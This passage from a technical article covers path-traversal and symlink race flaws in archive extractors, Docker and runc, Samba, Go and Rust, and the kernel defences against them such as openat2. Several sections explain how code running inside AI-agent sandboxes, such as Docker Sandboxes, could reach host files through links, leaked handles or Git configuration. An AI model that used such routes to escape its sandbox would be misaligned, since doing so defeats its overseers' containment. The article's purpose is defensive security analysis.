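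Python's *Security-announce* (2026) lists three filter flaws for June 2026 alone. Ulbrych's *tarfile.data_filter path traversal bypass allows writing outside the extraction directory* (2026) describes one of them, which involved links with empty or folder-like names. The cluster may partly reflect closer scrutiny. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) reports that CVEs for Python and its package installer tripled within a year.

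Writing such a check by hand is no easier. For people who couldn't upgrade, the June 2025 announcement included a few lines of code meant to reject any link whose target contained `..`. Python's security developer, Seth Larson, replaced them 25 minutes later. The original lines checked only hard links and split each target into only two parts, so they would have missed a `..` in the middle.

### The same repair in other languages

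In June 2018, the security company Snyk announced that it had found the flaw, which it named Zip Slip, in thousands of projects written in Java, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and the .NET languages. Java had the most cases because it had no central library for unpacking a whole archive. Programmers wrote their own loop over the entries or copied one from a forum, often without checking that each file would stay inside the destination folder.

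JavaScript programmers did have such a library in node-tar, which the package manager npm uses. It blocks writes outside the destination unless the caller turns this protection off, but its maintainers had to fix it repeatedly.

| Flaw | What node-tar overlooked |
| --- | --- |
| CVE-2021-32804 | It removed the slash at the front of a path once, but the path could begin with several |
| CVE-2021-32803 | It remembered a folder that a link had since replaced |
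| CVE-2021-37701 | The same, when names differed in letter case or contained backslashes |
| CVE-2021-37712 | The same, with Unicode variants and Windows short names |
| CVE-2021-37713 | Windows paths that name a drive but have no slash after it |
| CVE-2026-23745 | It cleaned up the names of entries but not the targets of links |
| CVE-2026-23950 | macOS treats `ß` and `ss` as equivalent |
| CVE-2026-24842 | It checked a hard link's target from one folder and created the link from another |

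The 2021 flaws all date from August and the 2026 flaws from January. Several repeat mistakes that Git's developers had already made, including the outdated record of a folder. The last has the same cause as CVE-2026-11940 in Python.

tar-fs, a smaller JavaScript library, has a similar history. Intruder's *CVE-2025-59343* (2025) describes how an attacker who could predict the destination folder could bypass the library's link check. In December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-145489* (2026) reported another way to escape the folder through links, in versions released after that flaw was fixed.

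Different tools can read different contents from the same archive. The Python package installer uv switched to a new tar parser in October 2026. One aim was to reduce uv's exposure to archives that parsers interpret differently, according to *tar-codec* (Woodruff, 2026).

### Compatibility against unread warnings

Löwis and Gustäbel had a reasonable case. The format allows absolute paths and links, backups depend on them, and tarfile did what the standard described. A stricter default would break correctly written programs. The same objection persuaded the Linux developers to turn off their restriction on links in `/tmp`. Viktorin didn't dispute that tarfile behaved as documented, but called this "beside the point".

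The argument for the old default depended on callers reading the warning and acting on it, but most in Trellix's sample didn't. Failures under the new default are also easier to notice and fix. A programmer whose backup script stops working gets an error that gives the reason and can fix it by naming another filter, whereas someone who unpacks a stranger's archive without protection gets no sign that anything is wrong.

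The later bypasses don't weaken this argument much. As Python's developers pointed out, an archive could already write anywhere when the caller used no filter, so a bypass only puts users back in that position. When the developers repair a filter, every program that uses it gets the fix with the next Python update, whereas Java's hand-written loops each needed their own repair. Users can still trust a filter too much, and Viktorin warned that tarfile remained unsuitable for untrusted archives without further checks.

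The new default also applies only to those who upgrade. Ubuntu's security team marks CVE-2007-4559 as "ignored" for older releases because the default there will not change, according to a note reproduced by Vulners. The change covers only tar archives. Viktorin left ZIP alone because Python's ZIP module was already strict by default. But on Windows, Python's general unpacking function, which accepts several formats, extracted ZIP entries outside the destination if their paths began with a drive letter, according to OSV's *PSF-2026-22* (2026).

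### When a language model makes the call

Trellix also tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, and found that it completed a script with a bare `extractall()`. Trellix blamed the public code Copilot was trained on. This single example from 2022 is weak evidence of how often current models do the same. But a model trained on old code may well reproduce the old call, whatever the documentation now says, and the call's effect depends on the version of Python.

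| Version | A bare `extractall()` |
| --- | --- |
| 3.11 and earlier | Trusts the archive |
| 3.12 and 3.13 | Trusts the archive and issues a warning |
| 3.14 and later | Applies the `data` filter |

A safe default protects the user even if the model's code doesn't specify a filter. But an agent may run its code on whatever Python version the user's machine has, and that version may predate the safe default. A harness that offers its own extraction tool can avoid this problem by always specifying the filter.

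Without such a tool, an agent will probably unpack archives through the shell. The harness then receives one command, but the archive may contain thousands of paths that no path policy checks.

The filters also don't protect files already in the destination. Tar archives often contain several versions of a file, and tarfile lets later entries overwrite earlier ones. An agent that unpacks an archive directly into its workspace can therefore accidentally replace the user's files, even if every path stays inside the folder. If a filter rejects an entry partway through, tarfile stops and leaves the files already written. PEP 706 recommends extracting into a new, empty folder, which protects existing files and makes a partial extraction easy to delete.

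## Copying files into a tree that someone else controls: Docker and runc

An archive's contents are fixed before a tool unpacks it, but the files in a running container can change while another program is using them. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine, including its own root directory. That root is an ordinary directory, such as `/srv/box`, on the host, which is the machine that runs the container. The container's `/etc/passwd` is therefore `/srv/box/etc/passwd` on the host.

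Programs on the host, usually running as root, set up a container and copy files in and out of it. Docker, the best-known tool for managing containers, starts them through a smaller program called runc. Podman and Kubernetes also use runc by default, according to *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), a summary from CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes. A flaw in runc can therefore affect much of the software that runs containers, including agent sandboxes that use Docker.

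Processes in the container can create links and rename directories throughout their tree. If they create a link to `/etc`, it should lead to the container's own `/etc`. But a host program that follows the link resolves it from the host's root directory and reaches the host's `/etc`. Docker's developers avoided this by resolving links in their own code, but that created a race.

### Resolving first and opening by name

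`docker cp` copies files between a container and the host. Docker used the function `FollowSymlinkInScope` to resolve the requested path as though it were inside the container. The function returned a host path, which Docker opened a little later. Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2018-15664*, explains that a process in the container could put a symbolic link into that path in the meantime. Docker would then follow the link as root on the host, which gave the attacker read and write access to any file on the host.

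Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, writes that another developer had mentioned such an attack earlier, but that they had thought the interval too short to exploit. In a simple ten-second test, Sarai got a host file in 2 of 336 attempts. A container can't start `docker cp` itself, so a real attacker has to wait for someone on the host to run it. At these odds, a job that copied a file out of the container every hour would read the wrong file about once a week.

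Writing to the host was easier than reading from it, although Docker had an extra protection for writes. Before unpacking the copied files, Docker used `chroot`, a call that changes a process's root directory, to confine itself to the destination's parent directory instead of the container's root. The attacker could redirect that parent directory. If the swap succeeded, Docker confined itself to the wrong directory and wrote all the files there.

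Red Hat's *CVE-2018-15664 docker* records that Docker's developers had merged a fix by early June 2019. Red Hat also noted that stopping the container before copying removes the race, because no process is left to change the path.

runc had a similar flaw, which Sarai (2021), in *CVE-2021-30465*, describes. While setting up a container, runc mounts directories into its tree, which makes their contents available at a chosen path. runc checked the path where a mount should go, then used the path again to make the mount. If the path ran through a volume (a directory shared between containers), a process in another container could replace the target with a link after the check. The mount then ended up outside the new container's tree.

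A misplaced mount did no harm by itself, because it was visible only in the new container's view of the machine. But the way Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, arranges volumes let an attacker use it to reach the host's files. Version 1.0.0-rc95 of runc fixed this by validating mount destinations.

In the 2019 slides *Securing Path Resolution*, Sarai points out that neither `O_NOFOLLOW` nor sanitising the path helps if someone replaces a component during resolution. Sarai's solution was to let a program restrict how the whole path is resolved.

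### Confining the walk with `openat2`

*Restricting path name lookup with openat2()* (Corbet, 2019) traces kernel developers' attempts to add such a restriction back to at least 2014. Linux 5.6 added it in 2020 as the system call `openat2`. A program passes the kernel a directory handle, a path and a set of rules, and the kernel applies the rules to every component of the path as it looks it up. The lookup is beneath-resolution if the rules forbid any step out of the directory.

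Suppose a host program is about to open `data/report.txt` in a container's tree, and a process in the container replaces `data` with a link to a host directory.

| Stage | Resolving first, then opening by name | `openat2` with beneath-resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup starts | The program resolves the path in its own code and gets `/srv/box/data/report.txt` | The program passes the kernel a handle to `/srv/box` and the path `data/report.txt` |
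| `data` becomes a link | The program's result is out of date, but it has no sign of this | The kernel has either already entered the real directory or will find the link |
| File is opened | The kernel walks the host path from the beginning and follows the link | The kernel finishes the same walk, refusing the link if it finds it |
| Result | A handle to a file outside the tree | A handle to the file inside the tree, or an error |

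With `openat2`, the kernel checks each step of the path while following it and returns an open handle, so the program doesn't have to reuse a path that was checked earlier.

The table below shows four of the rules listed in the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*. All four block magic links, which are entries in `/proc`, a directory where the kernel presents information about running processes. For example, `/proc` has a magic link for each file a process has open. Following one takes the walk directly to that file, wherever it is, without resolving a path. Each result in the table is for one rule used alone, starting from a handle to `/srv/box`, and assumes that all the files exist.

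| Requested path | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `logs/today.txt` | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |
| `latest`, a link to `logs/today.txt` | Opens it | Opens it | Refuses | Opens it |
| `../notes.txt` | Refuses | Opens `/srv/box/notes.txt` | Opens `/srv/notes.txt` | Opens `/srv/notes.txt` |
| `/notes.txt` | Refuses | Opens `/srv/box/notes.txt` | Opens `/notes.txt` | Opens `/notes.txt` |
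| `shared`, a link to `/srv/data` | Refuses | Opens `/srv/box/srv/data` | Refuses | Opens `/srv/data` |
| A magic link | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits containers because it gives absolute links the meaning they have for the container's own processes. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` suits programs that should treat any path that leaves the directory as an error, such as an archive tool or an agent's file tool. It allows `..` as long as the path stays inside the directory, but rejects a path that leaves and comes back, like the one that made Python's tarfile create a folder outside its destination.

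`RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` is not enough to confine a program, because `..` and absolute paths can still lead out. It also blocks harmless links, and the manual page warns that using it everywhere may break working systems. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently refuse magic links, but the manual page advises programs to request `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly in case this changes.

The older call `openat` ignores unknown options, so a program that asked an old kernel for a new protection would have got an unprotected open without warning. `openat2` returns an error instead.

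### Renames during the walk

A step down into a subdirectory can't take the walk out of the tree unless it crosses a link or a mount. A `..` is riskier because it leads to the directory's current parent, which may have changed since the walk entered the directory. Normally the kernel stops the walk from going any higher once it gets back to the starting directory. But if someone has moved the current directory out of the tree, its parents are outside too, and the walk can keep going up without ever reaching the starting directory.

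The kernel therefore checks after each `..` whether anyone has renamed or mounted something since the walk began. If so, and the kernel can't verify that the walk stayed inside, `openat2` fails with `EAGAIN`, and the program can try again. The kernel doesn't check whether the change affected this path, so unrelated renames and mounts can also cause the error.

This caused trouble when runc began to rely more heavily on `openat2` in late 2025. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) reports that runc tried each call up to 32 times before giving up with a message about a possible attack. Some companies that distribute runc then found that containers occasionally failed to start on busy machines. When Sarai kept all 16 cores of a laptop busy with renames, about 3% of attempts failed. After adding more retries and a time limit, Sarai saw no failures in more than 50,000 tests.

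An attacker who won every race against Dean and Hu's repeated permission checks got the forbidden file. With `openat2`, an attacker who keeps renaming directories can make the retries fail, but can't make the call return a file outside the tree.

### libpathrs and the slow spread of `openat2`

According to the manual page, glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, has no function for `openat2`, so C programmers have to call it through a generic system-call function. Sarai wrote a library, libpathrs, to make `openat2` easier to use. According to docs.rs' *pathrs 0.2.5*, a program first opens a root directory, then uses the library to resolve a path inside it. The library returns a handle, which the program can reopen for reading or writing. The library supports C, Rust, Go and Python but runs only on Linux.

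On kernels without `openat2`, libpathrs resolves paths in user code, which Sarai calls "more finicky" in the 2024 talk *libpathrs*. In theory the library works on kernels as old as 2.6.39, but its documentation strongly recommends at least 5.6, and some of its protections need 6.8. Even on a new kernel, `openat2` can be blocked, because some programs restrict which system calls they may make. The libpathrs changelog describes a change that makes the library resolve paths in user code in that case.

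The changelog also records a flaw in libpathrs itself, fixed in a November 2025 release. The code treated opening a symbolic link in `/proc` as an indivisible operation when the link was the last component of the path, but this is true only of magic links.

Sarai (2019) described the long-term goal as moving most programs that handle untrusted directory trees to libpathrs. Seven years later, Docker and runc still had unprotected code. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-88p7-qqf5* (2026) describes another `docker cp` race, which occurred while Docker was preparing the container's volumes. Docker resolved a path with `GetResourcePath`, then used the result to create a missing file or directory. Between these two steps, a process in the container could insert a link that made Docker create an empty file or directory on the host. Red Hat had noted in 2019, while investigating the earlier flaw, that `GetResourcePath`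 relies on `FollowSymlinkInScope`.

Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-42306* covers the next step of the same operation. After creating the file or directory, Docker used that path again to mount the volume, and a link could redirect the mount onto a host path. OSV's *CVE-2026-42306* (2026) lists Docker Engine 29.5.1 as the fixed version. Docker addressed the creation race by switching to the Go standard library's `os.Root`, which keeps each operation inside a directory the program has opened.

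A runc flaw from June 2026 didn't require a race. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41579* explains that runc built paths by appending names in `/dev` to the container's root path as text, then deleted files and created links at those paths. If an image (the template for a container) had a link in place of `/dev`, runc made these changes in a host directory. The damage was limited because runc could delete only files called `ptmx` and create only a fixed set of links. Docker users weren't exposed because Docker puts a read-only layer with its own `/dev` over the image, which Podman and containerd don't do. Debian's *CVE-2026-41579* lists runc 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0 as fixed.

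`openat2` can't delete files or create links directly. A program has to use it to open the parent directory, then delete the file or create the link using a single name relative to that handle. Programmers who protect only their calls to `open` will therefore leave other operations, such as deletion and link creation, exposed.

Other operating systems have comparable options. FreeBSD had one first, `O_BENEATH`, but according to the Linux manual page, a bug made it effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which now works like the Linux rule. On macOS, `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` makes an open fail if any component is a symbolic link, but the program must still handle `..` itself. Windows lets a program open a path relative to a directory handle and, with `OBJ_DONT_REPARSE`, refuse every symbolic link and junction on the way. The macOS and Windows options also reject links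 that stay inside the tree, so they suit only programs that can do without links.

### A leaked handle to a host directory

Handles protect a program from changes to names, but they can also give a process access it shouldn't have. A process that holds a handle to a directory can keep using the handle after moving into a container where no path leads to that directory.

Before it starts a container's program, runc has files and directories open on the host. From version 1.0.0-rc93 on, it accidentally left a handle to a host directory open in the process that was about to become the container. This caused CVE-2024-21626, which OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024) rates 8.6 out of 10. A malicious image could use a magic link to make the container's working directory resolve to that host directory. The program then started there and could reach the rest of the host's filesystem. The container's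 root directory didn't stop it, because a process that starts outside that root never reaches it when moving up through parent directories.

runc's developers had assumed that a process could no longer change to an outside directory once it had entered the container. Version 1.1.12 made four changes:

- runc checks that the working directory is inside the container before starting the program.
- It closes its internal handles at the last moment before the start.
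- It no longer leaks the handle that made the attack possible.
- It marks its other handles so that the kernel closes them automatically when a new program starts.

The check on the working directory works even if runc leaks another handle in future. The developers also examined three other runtimes, crun, youki and LXC, and found no leaked handle that an attacker could use, though none of the three checked the working directory. youki did leak a handle to a directory, but that directory was the container's own root, and the advisory attributes youki's safety to "pure luck".

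An agent harness could make the same mistake. It might have a directory outside the workspace open when it starts a sandboxed command. If the command inherits the handle to that directory, a sandbox that restricts only paths may not stop the command from using it.

### The wrong file inside the right tree

In November 2025, Sarai announced three more runc flaws, each rated 7.3. They all involved `/proc`, where some files contain settings for the whole machine. A container needs its own `/proc`, so runc mounts harmless files over the sensitive ones. It also writes to `/proc` to apply security labels, which limit what the container's processes may do.

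| Flaw | What runc meant to use | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-31133 | The container's `/dev/null`, an empty device, as a cover for a sensitive file | If it was a link to another `/proc` file, runc mounted that file with write access |
| CVE-2025-52565 | A terminal device for the container's console | The same |
| CVE-2025-52881 | The `/proc` file that sets a security label | If the path led to another `/proc` file, runc didn't apply the label, or changed a setting on the host |

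runc had already moved into the container's root when it made the first two kinds of mount, so a link couldn't lead to an ordinary host file, but it could still lead to a dangerous file in the container's own `/proc`. Beneath-resolution alone doesn't prevent this, because the path lookup never leaves the tree. Sarai points out in *how can we make procfs safe?* that a program that uses `/proc` needs to reach one specific file there.

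In 2019, runc's developers found that an attacker could redirect the security label to a fake file outside `/proc`. Their fix checked that the file was a real `/proc` file, but any other `/proc` file also passed the check. Sarai writes that the developers knew about this weakness and had discussed it at conferences as "future work", but others reported it before the more thorough fix was ready.

runc also had a check that failed open. If `/dev/null` was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive files uncovered, so the container could read them. The repair for all three flaws took more than 20 patches. Among other things, runc now verifies through a handle that the object it has opened really is the null device.

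Sarai calls the flaws "very easy-to-make" and reports that crun and youki appeared to have similar ones. User namespaces, which can give a container a root account with no special rights on the host, protected well against the two mount flaws even without the patches. An attacker could still get runc to mount the wrong file, but ordinary file permissions stopped the container from writing to it. For the redirected writes, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root privileges. LXC's developers don't treat such attacks as security flaws in LXC, because they already consider containers without user namespaces insecure.

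### Sandboxes for coding agents

Docker also sells Docker Sandboxes, which runs each AI agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent still needs the user's project, so programs on the host share the workspace with the virtual machine and copy files in and out. These programs have to open paths in a directory that the sandbox can rearrange, just as `docker cp` does.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026) lists 12 vulnerabilities in the product for 2026. In four of them, a host program followed a link or used a path again after checking it.

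| Flaw | Severity | Host program | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-77179 | 9.4 | The file server that shares the workspace on macOS | Reopened a deleted file by its stored path |
| CVE-2026-79994 | 8.7 | The relay that connects the sandbox to services on the host | Checked that a path was in the workspace, then connected by path |
| CVE-2026-103916 | 8.4 | `sbx cp`, the product's copy command | Followed links in the workspace to other host files |
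| CVE-2026-17106 | 7.1 | The code that unpacks copied files | Checked names as text, then let the system follow links |

The virtual machine didn't prevent these attacks because the host programs opened the files with the user's privileges. CVE-2026-17106 came from a shared Docker library and had the same cause as the simplest archive flaws in the previous section. OSV's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026) lists Docker's command-line program and Docker Compose as affected too. Imperva, the security company that found the flaw, points out in *WP CopyEscape* that just retrieving a file from a compromised agent's sandbox could expose the host.

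An agent could also trigger the `sbx cp` flaw by accident. If, for convenience, it created a link in the workspace to a folder elsewhere, a later copy to the link's path could overwrite files in that folder on the host. According to Docker's release notes (2026), version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, blocks such links.

Docker Sandboxes has to store the locations of shared directories as paths, because a handle disappears when the program that holds it ends. Since version 0.53.0, it checks whether each path still leads to the same place when a sandbox restarts. If a path doesn't, Docker tells the user to restore the original path or set up the mount or sandbox again.

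### What beneath-resolution does not cover

If a file inside the tree has a second hard link outside it, `openat2` will open the file whichever of its rules the program applies, because the path never leaves the tree. The program can use the handle to find out how many links the file has, but it can't tell from the count where the other names are, and some legitimate files have several links.

Mounts are another exception. If someone has mounted `/srv/data` at `/srv/box/data`, the files in `/srv/data` count as inside the tree, and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` allows access to them. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` refuses to cross into any mount, but containers use mounts to share files on purpose, so this rule would often block legitimate work.

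A mount can also have permissions its user didn't intend. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes a case in Docker Sandboxes where a user shared a host directory as read-only. Docker applied the restriction to the mount in the agent's container, but the directory remained writable at another path in the virtual machine. Beneath-resolution can't correct this, since both paths lead to a directory the user had agreed to share.

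Finally, a write that stays inside the tree can still do harm. An agent can delete the user's work or change a file that other software trusts. CVE-2026-121614, another flaw on stack.watch's list, involved a project's Git configuration, which can name programs for Git to run. If the user had shared the project with write access, code in the sandbox could edit that configuration. When Docker Sandboxes later ran certain Git commands on the host, Git could start the named program there, outside the virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes fixed this in version 0.50.0.

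## Replacing path names with handles: Samba, Go and Rust

Docker and runc replaced unsafe path lookups a few at a time, often after someone reported a flaw. The developers of Samba, a file server that lets Windows and Unix machines share files, began the same way in 2019. Within two months they concluded they would have to rewrite most of the server's file layer around handles. Go and Rust programmers can now use libraries that do much of this work, although both languages also offer ordinary calls that take a path.

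### Why Samba's developers gave up on single fixes

Samba gives its clients access to a directory tree called a share and has to keep them inside it. In May 2019, Michael Hanselmann of Google reported a race in how Samba created directories. The server checked that the new directory's path was inside the share, then created the directory by path. If a client replaced part of the path with a symbolic link between these steps, Samba created the directory outside the share.

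Samba already protected file opens against this race. It changed into the file's parent directory, checked that this directory was inside the share, opened the file with `O_NOFOLLOW` using only the last component of its path, and changed back. A process stays in its working directory even if someone renames that directory, so the working directory served as a handle.

Jeremy Allison, a Samba developer, extended this method to creating directories. According to the discussion in Samba's bug tracker, Hanselmann ran the patched server in a loop and still found new directories outside the share. The cause was elsewhere in Samba, which briefly took on root's privileges between the check and the creation to look up an account identifier. The code that gave up those privileges also changed back to the working directory by its path, so a client could redirect Samba after the check had passed.

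A corrected patch passed Hanselmann's test, but Hanselmann then pointed out that most other calls that took a multi-part path probably had the same weakness. These included calls that changed permissions or extended attributes (extra labels stored with a file). Some were hard to fix individually. For example, renaming a file involves two paths, but a process has only one working directory. Linux also had no calls for reading or setting extended attributes relative to a directory handle.

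The developers considered confining the server to the share with `chroot`, but this would have changed where absolute links inside the share pointed. They could also have wrapped every path-based call in the change-check-return sequence, which required fewer code changes but made the server slower. They chose to give each operation a handle to the containing directory and a single name within it.

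### Two years of rewriting

*The long road to a fix for CVE-2021-20316* (Corbet, 2022) describes how the developers did this without revealing the flaw. The job was too large to do in private, so they worked in public and called it a modernisation. Over two years, Allison contributed 1,638 changes to Samba, 17% of the project's total, and most were for the rewrite. Ralph Böhme contributed 1,261 changes to Samba in that time, and two other developers contributed several hundred each.

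Much of the work was in code unrelated to the original report. Version 1 of SMB, the protocol that Samba's clients use, identifies files by path, so Samba turned it off by default in September 2019. Plug-in modules, such as virus scanners, expected full paths. The storage system Ceph had no call for listing a directory through a handle. Some customers relied on an option that let links point outside a share. Allison argued that "complexity is the enemy of security" and wanted to move that option into a separate module so that the main program could always refuse such links.

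Samba 4.15.0, released in September 2021, completed the rewrite. The developers disclosed the flaw in January 2022 under two numbers. Red Hat lists CVE-2021-43566 for creating directories outside the share, while CVE-2021-20316 covers reading or changing file metadata there. Samba's *CVE-2021-20316* states that the metadata problem could not be patched in earlier versions. The attack required either the old protocol or a share also available through NFS, another file-sharing system. The test program won the race only on a slowed and heavily loaded server, and the developers knew of no real attacks.

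Samba 4.15 still receives paths from its clients and uses path-based calls to check whether a file exists. It then opens the file, checks that it is inside the share, and reads or changes its metadata only through the handle. The advisory states a belief that this "completely eliminated" symbolic-link races from version 4.15.0 onward.

Symbolic links continued to cause other flaws. In October 2022, Samba's developers fixed CVE-2022-3592, which they had introduced in version 4.17. That version followed symbolic links in its own code to check where they pointed, but the check missed a case, so a client could create a link that led the server outside the share. This was a mistake in path resolution, not a race, and a handle doesn't help if the program opened the wrong file.

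The early versions of the new design were also slower. Lendecke (2022), in *Performance Improvents in Samba’s Pathname Handling*, reports that manufacturers who build Samba into their products complained. Lendecke traced the system calls Samba made when a client opened one file four levels deep, and separately measured the processor time for fetching 10,000 files.

| Version | Lines in the system-call trace | Processor time for 10,000 files |
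| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.12 | 29 | 1.62 s |
| 4.16 | 45 | 2.02 s |
| 4.17 (for the time, the development version of September 2022) | 17 | 1.73 s |

Many places in version 4.16 still used the change-check-return sequence. Version 4.17 removed it from the first stage of path handling, and the trace became shorter than it had been before the slowdown. So the extra calls came mainly from imitating a handle with the working directory, and using real handles removed many of them. But deleting a directory still used the old sequence at every step, because Samba didn't keep a handle to the parent directory.

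### Whether the Unix interface is at fault

The rewrite convinced Allison that the problem went beyond Samba. In *Symbolic links Considered Harmful*, Allison calls the Unix file interface "profoundly broken" and blames symbolic links that ordinary users can create. Allison argues that the interface was elegant until 4.2BSD, a version of Unix from Berkeley, introduced those links, and that developers have been patching the consequences ever since. In a comment on Corbet's article, Allison added that every call that takes a path is unsafe unless programmers are "insanely careful" and that nobody ever is.

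Some readers of LWN, the Linux news site that reported on Allison's talk, thought this went too far. Sesse (2022), in *The trouble with symbolic links*, objected that most applications, unlike file servers, don't need to know whether a path contains a link. Another reader answered that nearly every program that handles directory trees is broken, but in many cases users can only harm themselves.

Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition explains much of this disagreement. A text editor in a private directory has no attacker to race against, while Samba lets clients rearrange the directory tree it is working in. But an editor can also be vulnerable, as vi was when root used it in another user's directory.

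ras (2022), writing in the same discussion, blamed races in general instead of links. Temporary files, hard links and renames have caused similar flaws, and ras argued that most of them would disappear if Unix supported transactions, which make several file operations take effect together or not at all. Another reader noted that Windows has had file transactions but that Microsoft has deprecated them. Transactions would have prevented the race in Samba, but they would not have helped with CVE-2022-3592 or with a link that was in a downloaded project from the start.

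### Libraries that stay inside one directory

The idea of using a directory handle to limit what a program can reach is older than Samba's rewrite. Robert Watson and colleagues presented Capsicum in 2010, and FreeBSD later included it. Once a process enters Capsicum's capability mode, it can't open files by absolute path. It can use only the handles it holds and paths relative to a directory handle, and the kernel keeps those lookups beneath that directory. The rule applies to the entire process, including library code written without it in mind.

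cap-std, a Rust library, offers a similar model without that enforcement. A program opens a directory as an object and then reaches files through it. The rest of the program can still use Rust's ordinary path functions, so the protection depends on programmers choosing the library every time. In 2024, its maintainers fixed a flaw in how it handled special names on Windows. The library blocked device names such as `COM1`, but not the spelling with a superscript digit, which Windows treats as the same device.

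Go added this model to its standard library in February 2025 as `os.Root`. A program first opens a directory as a root and then calls methods on it (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*). The first version could open, create and remove files, make directories, read a file's metadata, and open a subdirectory as a new root. It couldn't yet rename files or create symbolic links.

A root accepts `..` and symbolic links as long as they stay inside it. According to Go's documentation, a root refuses absolute links. The original proposal compares this behaviour to `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, but the first version of `os.Root` used the older `openat` calls on Unix, which work on more systems, and resolved paths in its own code. Resolving paths this way makes those with many components, or with `..`, considerably slower to open.

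`os.Root` deliberately lets a path cross into a mounted filesystem. Neil reasons that `os.Root` should protect against anything an ordinary user can create, such as a link, but not against things only root can create. It doesn't block device files or the special files in `/proc` either, so it wouldn't have prevented runc's November 2025 flaws.

The protection also varies between platforms.

| Platform | How a root refers to its directory | Consequence |
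| --- | --- | --- |
| Unix | A handle | The root follows the directory if someone renames it |
| Windows | A handle | Nobody can rename or delete the directory while the root is open |
| JavaScript | A path | An attacker can swap in a link after the check |
| Plan 9 | A path, which Go cleans up as text | The system has no symbolic links |
| WASI, for WebAssembly programs | Depends on the program that runs the code | The protection may be incomplete |

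The same path can have different results on Unix and Windows. If a program opens `a/../b`, Unix looks up `a` and follows it if it is a link, while Windows opens `b` even if `a` doesn't exist.

Neil recommends `os.Root` wherever a program joins a fixed directory to a file name from outside. Archive tools do this, and so does an agent's file tool that joins the workspace to a path from the model. A command-line program that writes to a location its user has chosen shouldn't use `os.Root`, because the user may want to write to any location on the machine.

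Go's developers have since fixed at least three flaws in `os.Root` itself.

| Flaw | Fixed | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-22873 | May 2025 | A name ending in `../` could open the root's parent directory, though not the files in it |
| CVE-2026-27139 | March 2026 | Listing a directory could return metadata about a file outside the root |
| CVE-2026-32282 | April 2026 | On Linux, changing a file's permissions could affect a file outside the root if someone swapped in a link after the check |

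The last flaw arose because an older Linux call ignores the instruction not to follow links, so `os.Root` had to check for a link and then change the permissions in a separate step, which brought back the race. The fix uses a newer call, `fchmodat2`, where the kernel has it. None of the three flaws let a program read or overwrite the contents of files outside the root. Programs that use `os.Root` got the fixes by rebuilding with a newer version of Go.

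### Deleting a directory tree

In *Secure Applications Need Flexible Operating Systems* (1997), David Mazières and Frans Kaashoek described a race in deleting directory trees. Many Unix systems ran a nightly job as root that searched `/tmp` for old files and deleted them. Deleting a symbolic link removes only the link, but the kernel still follows links earlier in the path, so the job was unsafe.

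Suppose the job finds the directory `/tmp/old`, which contains `report.txt`. After the job lists the directory, the directory's owner renames it and puts a link to `/srv/shared` in its place.

| Step | Using paths | Using handles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check the directory | Confirms that `/tmp/old` is a directory and not a link | Opens `old` relative to a handle to `/tmp`, refusing a link |
| List its contents | Reads `/tmp/old` and finds `report.txt` | Reads the directory through the new handle and finds `report.txt` |
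| The owner swaps in the link | `/tmp/old` now leads to `/srv/shared` | The handle still refers to the original directory |
| Delete the file | Deletes `/srv/shared/report.txt` | Deletes `report.txt` from the original directory |
| Delete the directory | Fails, because `old` is now a link | Fails, because `old` is now a link |

With handles, the job uses a single call to open the directory and reject a link, then starts every later step from the handle that call returns. For a deeper tree, it repeats this at each level.

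This doesn't guarantee that the job deletes the file it examined. Linux deletes files by name, even relative to a handle, so someone could still replace `report.txt` in the original directory just before the deletion. The job would delete the new file, but the damage would stay within that directory. FreeBSD has a call, `funlinkat`, that deletes a name only if it still refers to a file the program has open.

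Rust's standard function for deleting a directory tree, `remove_dir_all`, had the same race until January 2022. It checked for symbolic links, which it was not supposed to follow, but then used the path again. The flaw, CVE-2022-21658, affected versions 1.0.0 through 1.58.0. Version 1.58.1 opens each directory with `O_NOFOLLOW` and deletes its contents relative to the handle. The Rust developers warned that adding another check before calling the old function wouldn't help. On macOS before version 10.10 and on Redox, a small operating system written in Rust, the function stayed vulnerable because those systems lacked the necessary calls.

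### An audit of the Rust coreutils

An agent with a shell tool constantly uses basic Unix commands such as `cp`, which copies files, and `rm`, which deletes them. On most Linux systems, these commands come from GNU coreutils, a package written in C. In October 2025, Ubuntu switched to uutils, a rewrite of coreutils in Rust. Rust's compiler prevents many of the memory errors that cause security flaws in C programs.

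Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security company Zellic to audit uutils before including it in a long-term support release. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues, 73 in the most security-sensitive tools and 40 in the rest. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Zellic's ratings for those 73: 7 critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low.

Canonical published 44 of the issues as CVEs. According to the descriptions reproduced in *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026), 18 of them concern paths, links or races.

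| Kind of flaw | CVEs | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone can swap a file or directory between two calls | 10 | `chcon`, `cp`, `install` (2), `mkfifo`, `mv` (2), `split`, `touch`, shared code for walking directories |
| A new file or directory is briefly open to other users | 2 | `cp`, `mkdir` |
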